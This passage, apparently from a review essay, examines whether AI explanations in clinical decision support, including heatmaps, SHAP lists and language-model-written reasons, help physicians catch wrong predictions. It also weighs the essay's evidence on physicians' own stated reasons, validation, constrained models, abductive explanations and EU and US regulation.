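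Clinicians missed the fault even though these explanations were faithful enough to reveal it. They had to notice that the heatmap highlighted the wrong area, infer that the model was relying on age, and conclude that its answer was worthless for this patient. A sentence such as "this score is high mainly because the patient is over 80" would remove the first two steps. The trial did not test such a sentence, so its result is stronger evidence against heatmaps than against explanation in general.

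He and colleagues attached bad explanations to their model's insulin doses. For ten cases, they shuffled the features and their contributions and had experts check that the result made no medical sense. With these explanations, which the clinicians were not expecting, the system raised a combined score of accuracy and confidence by less, and sometimes lowered it, especially for junior clinicians. Some clinicians may have believed the explanations, while others may have rightly distrusted them but also rejected a good dose as a result. The combined score can't distinguish between these responses.

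Experiments that use only correct advice can't detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot that included only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. In such a pilot, any explanation that makes people follow the advice more will also make them more accurate, even if it would persuade them equally well to follow wrong advice.

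### Reasons written by a language model

Most of the experiments with heatmaps and feature lists date from before 2025. Newer trials have tested written explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed skin images to 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw an image model's prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

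GPT-4V had to justify the image model's prediction, right or wrong. Its explanations misled some members of the public who had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. The image model had called one unusual but harmless mole melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This sounded convincing because asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma.

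| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation improved accuracy the most overall, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. But the researchers had arranged for the model to be right in 10 of every 12 cases. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the written explanation would lose its advantage over the prediction alone once the model was right less than about 58% of the time. An average gain in accuracy therefore depends on the model as much as on the explanation, and here the text mainly made people follow the model more.

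The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph without any medical history. Their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time without help, and help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Written explanations brought the smallest gain, 17.7 points. This was 8.1 points less than the gain from the prediction alone, but the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.268). Wrong predictions did not noticeably reduce the physicians' accuracy in any format.

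Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, published after the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu said that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for others it may become part of the evidence. That is plausible, and medical students relied on the model more than the physicians did. But the accuracy of physicians who are right about one time in nine can't fall much further, and it doesn't change when they replace their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis.

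The same problem affects the study's measure of deference, which counts participants as deferential if they were never right when the model was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three images that the model got wrong. At an accuracy of 11.5%, nearly three in four physicians would get all of them wrong even without the model's influence.

The written explanations did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any help, and the improvement held even when the model was wrong. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that an explanation can help doctors know when to doubt an answer. When physicians saw the prediction and the written explanation before forming their own opinion, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first. Final accuracy was about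 the same in both orders.

In another imaging trial, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of written explanation (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, which were a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

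Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer (p = 0.040). This is the strongest result in favour of fuller explanations, but part of it comes from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues analysed only the cases in which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, though this also removed many of the cases where help could make a difference.

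Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to find errors. Their results support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a short answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time with the short answer. With the list, they followed the wrong leading diagnosis in 63% of cases when its explanation was otherwise correct and in 80% when the explanation was wrong too. Despite this difference, radiologists found the formats about equally helpful.

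GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases. The effect of the list is still striking, because doctors themselves list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can look complete, so the reader stops looking for others. Radiologists accepted wrong answers most often with the format that the researchers had chosen because it resembles ordinary clinical reasoning.

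## Should a model's explanation resemble a physician's justification?

Given the radiologists' results with GPT-4, it isn't obvious that developers should aim for resemblance. People who think they should usually start from the physician's responsibility for the decision. Suppose a model puts a transplant patient's risk of rejection at 70% and the physician orders a biopsy, which can cause bleeding. The patient will ask why he needs it, and a colleague may ask whether dehydration could have raised the creatinine. The physician can't answer either of them by saying "The score was 70." Saying "Creatinine has risen from 1.4 to 1.9 since May, and there are new donor-specific antibodies" would at least begin to answer both, and anyone with the file can check it in a minute.

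If the patient's file supports a biopsy, the physician can write the justification herself, because she has her own reasons and the score only prompted her to look. If the file doesn't support one, a fluent explanation from the software only helps her word a decision she can't defend.

That works well when she agrees with the model's estimate. It helps less when the model gives a warning but the file looks fine to her. According to *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, explanations are most important in such cases, because the expert has to decide whether to rely on the system. To decide, she needs to know what the model responded to, in terms she can check against the patient. Responsibility is therefore a good argument for explanations in clinical language, provided that they describe what the model did.

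### Holzinger's proposal

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, proposed judging explanations by how useful they are to an expert. They use "explainability" in a technical sense, to mean pointing out the parts of the data and the model that contributed to a result. "Causability" is the extent to which an explanation gives a person causal understanding effectively, efficiently and to that person's satisfaction in a given setting. The same chart could therefore have high causability for a cardiologist and almost none for a patient. They have in mind the kind of explanation physicians give each other in medical reports.

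A physician's explanation already refers to a human understanding of disease. Most machine-learning models contain only correlations, so Holzinger and colleagues think someone must either build a causal model or work out how the machine's terms map onto human ones. *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (Holzinger, 2021) adds that experts should be able to ask the system "why" and "what if". An ordinary risk model's answer to "what if" can be unreliable because, as *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* points out, changing an input can invalidate the assumptions on which developers built the model.

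*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents a questionnaire for measuring causability, called the System Causability Scale. It has ten statements, such as "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality", which the user rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the total divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1. As an illustration, one doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham tool, which estimates the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease from seven inputs such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The tool scored 0.86, with a 5 for understanding causality and a 3 for whether the data covered all the relevant causal factors.

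An example with one doctor and one tool can only show how the form works. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI (2025)* also criticises the scale as designed for brevity rather than validity. A worse problem is that none of the ten statements covers whether the explanation is true of the model, so a well-written but invented explanation could earn full marks on most of them. That hardly matters for Framingham, whose formula anyone can look up, but it matters a great deal for a model made of hundreds of boosted trees. The doctor may also have understood the causes from medical school rather than from the tool's explanation.

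The scale is best seen as a careful measure of plausibility. It could usefully supplement a test of faithfulness, but not replace one.

### Clinical language and clinical reasons

The standard objection to making a model's explanation resemble a physician's justification is that an explanation that sounds clinical can hide what the model relied on, such as the number of tests. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* describes how this can happen innocently, when an ambiguous explanation happens to confirm what the reader already believes, or dishonestly, when someone attributes the output to an irrelevant but acceptable feature to win trust.

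But the problem here is the false content, and an explanation in clinical wording can be true. For example, an explanation could read, "The score is high partly because the clinic has tested this patient six times in two months, which often means that someone was worried." Any physician can follow that sentence, and it would be true of such a model, although no physician would give it as her own reason for a score of 70.

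Better wording can make a model's explanation sound like a physician's justification, but only a change to the model can make the reasons behind its risk estimates resemble a physician's.

### Do physicians know their own reasons?

So far the physician's justification has served as the standard for a model's explanation. Psychologists have used a method called judgement analysis to test how well doctors' stated reasons match their decisions. A doctor judges a long series of cases described by the same few facts, or cues. The researchers fit a linear equation to her answers, much as LIME does to a model's outputs, and the coefficients show how much each cue influenced her. Then they ask her how much she thinks each cue influenced her.

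Evans, Harries and colleagues did this in 1993 with 35 family doctors around Plymouth, England, in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*. Each doctor rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to 130 invented patients, described by 13 cues that the researchers varied almost independently. The table compares what the doctors said with the results of the equations.

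| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Measurably more likely to prescribe (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Patient's wish for treatment | 27 | 16 |

Doctors were usually right about which cues they ignored but less reliable about which ones they used. Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once. Some of the gap between reported and measured use is probably statistical, since a cue with a small but real influence could easily fail to reach significance in 130 cases.

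*Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reviews similar work with specialists. Equations fitted to rheumatologists' judgements of how severe a patient's arthritis was, or how much it had changed, explained 73% of the variation in one study, and 88% when applied to new patients. The rheumatologists' own stated weights explained only 34% to 40%, and were sometimes no better than weighting every cue equally. Two rheumatologists who shared the same patients described quite similar approaches, but in practice one relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it.

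Another experiment in that review bears directly on feature lists. Two clinicians wanted to agree on which patients to admit to a trial. Their judgements of 90 cases correlated at 0.63. After they spent an hour discussing their decisions in detail, the correlation on new cases was 0.64. After another hour looking at graphs of the weights inferred from each other's decisions, the correlation rose to 0.76. This is only one pair of doctors, but they apparently learned something from the weights alone that they had not learned from an hour of exchanging reasons.

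When doctors explain their decisions, they may be reporting the information they looked at rather than the information that influenced them. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions (2000)*, 30 family doctors had to select the information they wanted for each case. Their ratings of importance resembled the pattern of what they had selected, not of what had influenced their decisions. A doctor who always checks the family history may sincerely say that it counted, even if it did not affect the decision.

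Harries (1995), *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, is closest to this subject because the family doctors in it also estimated patients' risk of heart disease. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 cues influenced a doctor. Stated and inferred weights matched moderately well, and Harries tested and rejected the possibility that the remaining mismatch was an artefact of using linear equations.

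In contrast to studies that found poor insight, *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients (2000)* found that 38 Swedish family doctors had good insight into their own strategies for judging written descriptions of real patients. Most used two or three of eight cues. Fewer cues may have made the task easier to describe. All these studies asked doctors for general weights, whereas the Charité physicians justified one estimate at a time, just after making it. Nobody has tested whether justifying estimates this way produces more accurate reports.

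Physicians' justifications still have value despite these findings, because a colleague can check a reason whether or not it influenced the physician's estimate. But the findings undermine the use of physicians' notes as evidence of how physicians think, and therefore as a guide to how a model should calculate risk. We would call a model's explanation unfaithful if it cited seven features when the model relied on four, and by the same standard many of these physicians' justifications were unfaithful.

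### Physicians' estimates against the iBox

A persuasive justification can also support a poor estimate. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence and human-based prediction and stratification of the risk*, nine transplant physicians estimated the chance that each of 400 kidneys would still be working seven years later. By then, 84 had failed. The researchers compared the physicians' estimates with those of the iBox, a published model for the same task.

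The iBox ranked the patients with a C-index of 0.789, against 0.638 to 0.786 for the physicians. The best physicians were almost as good at telling who was at higher risk, but much worse at estimating how high the risk was. The typical gap between predicted and observed survival was 6 percentage points for the iBox and 9 to 36 for the physicians, who mostly overestimated the risk. The physician who ranked patients best, a fellow, also had the largest gap. Half of this fellow's estimates put survival at 40% or lower, when about four in five kidneys survived. An explanation that perfectly reproduced this fellow's reasons would support a survival estimate that was far too low.

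The comparison somewhat favours the iBox. The 400 patients came from the cohort its developers used to build it, and the physicians saw 44 recorded items instead of the full file and the patient. Still, the iBox has also performed well in other hospitals and countries.

Anyone who wants a model to reason like a physician would also have to choose which physician, because physicians can differ in what they rely on. The researchers inferred from each doctor's estimates which ten items had mattered most. Agreement between these rankings was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was no better among senior doctors. Nearly all of the nine doctors relied on the estimated kidney filtration rate, but donor-specific antibodies were missing from three doctors' top ten, and two biopsy findings that the iBox uses were missing from everyone's. Overlap between items may exaggerate the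 disagreement, because two doctors can respond to the same problem through different measurements.

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) would avoid the question by using models that need no separate explanation. She argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. She also disputes that opaque models are more accurate when the input is a table of meaningful features, and thinks developers often give up readability without gaining accuracy.

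The first argument applies better to LIME's substitute equation than to SHAP. The iBox gives the second some support, since it calculates its result from eight items with published coefficients and did at least as well as every physician. It is unknown whether eight well-chosen features would also have matched the Charité's boosted trees on rejection and infection.

A readable model doesn't necessarily justify a risk estimate the way a physician would. A points score that adds 12 for a high CRP conveys no more about trends or general condition than a SHAP list does. Its advantage is that the score would fall by 12 if the CRP returned to normal, which was not true of the SHAP value of +12 in the earlier example. A physician can then compare the model's reasons with her own and know that the differences are real.

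### Relying on validation instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London questions whether medicine needs such reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. But some treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that doctors should ask for evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in a particular use, and care less about whether anyone can explain it.

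Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that doctors cannot use current methods to confirm that an individual prediction is right, and that readers tend to fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. They recommend thorough validation and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults. For example, "body size" on the Charité dashboard was useless to the physician at the screen but a good clue for whoever maintained the software.

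Validation can fail to show what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. A drug trial shows what happens when doctors give the drug, but a high AUC-ROC on old records shows only that the model ranks patients well under the care they received at the time. The model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have passed such a test, and someone had to inspect the model to find the danger. London's demand for validation in the intended use would address this problem if it meant a trial of the decisions doctors make with the model, but hospitals rarely have such a trial when they install a model.

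Validation also measures how often a model is right overall, but it can't show whether the model is right about a particular patient. Explanations are supposed to help doctors judge that, but in experiments so far they have seldom helped doctors spot a wrong prediction. A doctor should therefore choose a well-tested model with no explanation over a poorly tested one with a good explanation.

### Changing the model to fit clinical experience

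If a model's explanations can resemble a physician's only when the model itself does, developers can try to change the model. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) studied boosted trees that predicted ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer, using data from 85,432 US patients. Even after training on 68,345 of them, the model sometimes predicted higher survival when the tumour stage rose and everything else stayed the same.

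The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival. After discussing the majority answers with a clinical colleague, they chose nine features, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses, for which an increase should never improve survival. They then trained a second model constrained to follow that rule. Both models had an AUC-ROC of 0.77. The constrained model did better when trained on only 100 or 200 patients, but with more patients the two performed equally well.

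Constraining the model to match clinicians' expectations therefore did not reduce its accuracy, and no one could have chosen between the two models from the data alone. Unlike the experts' rules in the insulin system described earlier, which changed only the explanation, these constraints changed the model itself. A SHAP list for the constrained model would therefore be more sensible than one for the unconstrained model, and just as faithful.

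Six clinicians compared the two models on 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw a SHAP bar chart of the five most important features from each model and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. Each unit of difference between the two sets of SHAP values raised the odds of choosing the constrained model by about a third (p = 0.031), though the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 3% to 76%.

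This trend is encouraging but modest, and it doesn't mean that clinicians reliably picked the constrained model. Only one clinician judged each patient's case. Each model was trained on only 400 patients, and the researchers selected pairs with unusually large differences. A chart for a single patient also can't directly show that predicted survival rises with stage, so the clinicians had to react to whatever looked wrong in it.

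The method depends on clinicians being right. Vallon and colleagues found that constraints contrary to clinical experience reduced accuracy, so a loss of accuracy can help identify a bad rule. This check is less reliable in the asthma case, where a rule that asthma must never lower the risk would probably make the model slightly worse at predicting the old records but considerably safer to use. Rules about single features also don't cover trends, absences or the patient as a whole.

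### Sets of findings that suffice

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose using a different kind of explanation, called an abductive explanation. It is a minimal set of the patient's findings that guarantees the model's answer, whatever the values of the other features. If any finding is removed from the set, the guarantee no longer holds.

An invented example shows the attraction. Say a model flags a patient for rejection if creatinine is rising and donor-specific antibodies are present, or if the patient has had more than five blood tests in two months. A patient with all three findings has two abductive explanations:

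- rising creatinine and donor-specific antibodies
- more than five blood tests

The second shows that the test count alone would have raised the alarm. A SHAP list would include the count but not show that it was enough.

These explanations also handle absent findings better than SHAP does. If a fever would change this patient's result from "low risk" to "high risk", then "no fever" has to be in every set of findings that guarantees the low-risk result, however rare fever is. The SHAP explanation assigned "no fever" −1.5 points and omitted it from the list.

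Sonna and Grastien use the method to check whether a model agrees with clinicians about critical findings, which are each enough for a diagnosis on their own. Under their strict definition, a model is aligned on a patient with a critical finding if it makes the diagnosis and every abductive explanation includes that finding. On a breast cancer dataset, the best of three models met this definition for only about 14% of such patients. On a heart disease dataset, the best model met it for more than 94%.

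They also offer a looser definition, which requires only one explanation to include the critical finding. The rejection model above meets this definition because creatinine and antibodies form one of its two sets. It does not meet the strict definition, which is more useful to a physician worried about test counts.

The percentages mean little because no clinician chose the critical findings. Instead, the researchers looked for combinations of findings that occurred only in patients labelled positive. For breast cancer, they took few concave points in the outlines of the cell nuclei, together with a low texture value, to establish cancer. But smooth outlines suggest a benign tumour. The 357 cases counted as positive also match the number of benign tumours in this dataset, so the labels are almost certainly reversed, which a pathologist would have noticed. A reversal would not affect the definitions,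 and the method deserves a test with findings that doctors have chosen. It will be harder to apply to hundreds of continuous laboratory values than to the short lists of yes-or-no features used here.

### What the law requires

Neither European nor US law requires an explanation to resemble a physician's. The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for most software that informs treatment. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include details such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it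 too much.

A feature list could help meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require one, and a list alone would not be enough because it doesn't cover the system's accuracy or limits. It is debatable whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" if physicians misread its feature list.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation from whoever used the AI system, such as a hospital. The explanation must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. That is closer to a physician's justification than to a SHAP chart, since the decision includes how the physician interpreted the score. But the right applies only to uses on a separate list in the Act, which includes triage of emergency patients but not medical devices in general. A patient with a transplant-risk score would therefore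 usually not have this right.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and from August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The US rule, by contrast, is a condition for an exemption. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that fails this condition can still reach the market, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device.

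In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said such a review needs a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient and warnings about missing inputs. A list of five features and their weights covers only a small part of this. The FDA also treated software that outputs a risk score for a specific condition as a device, so a typical risk model would not have qualified for the exemption even with a better explanation. The agency relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026.
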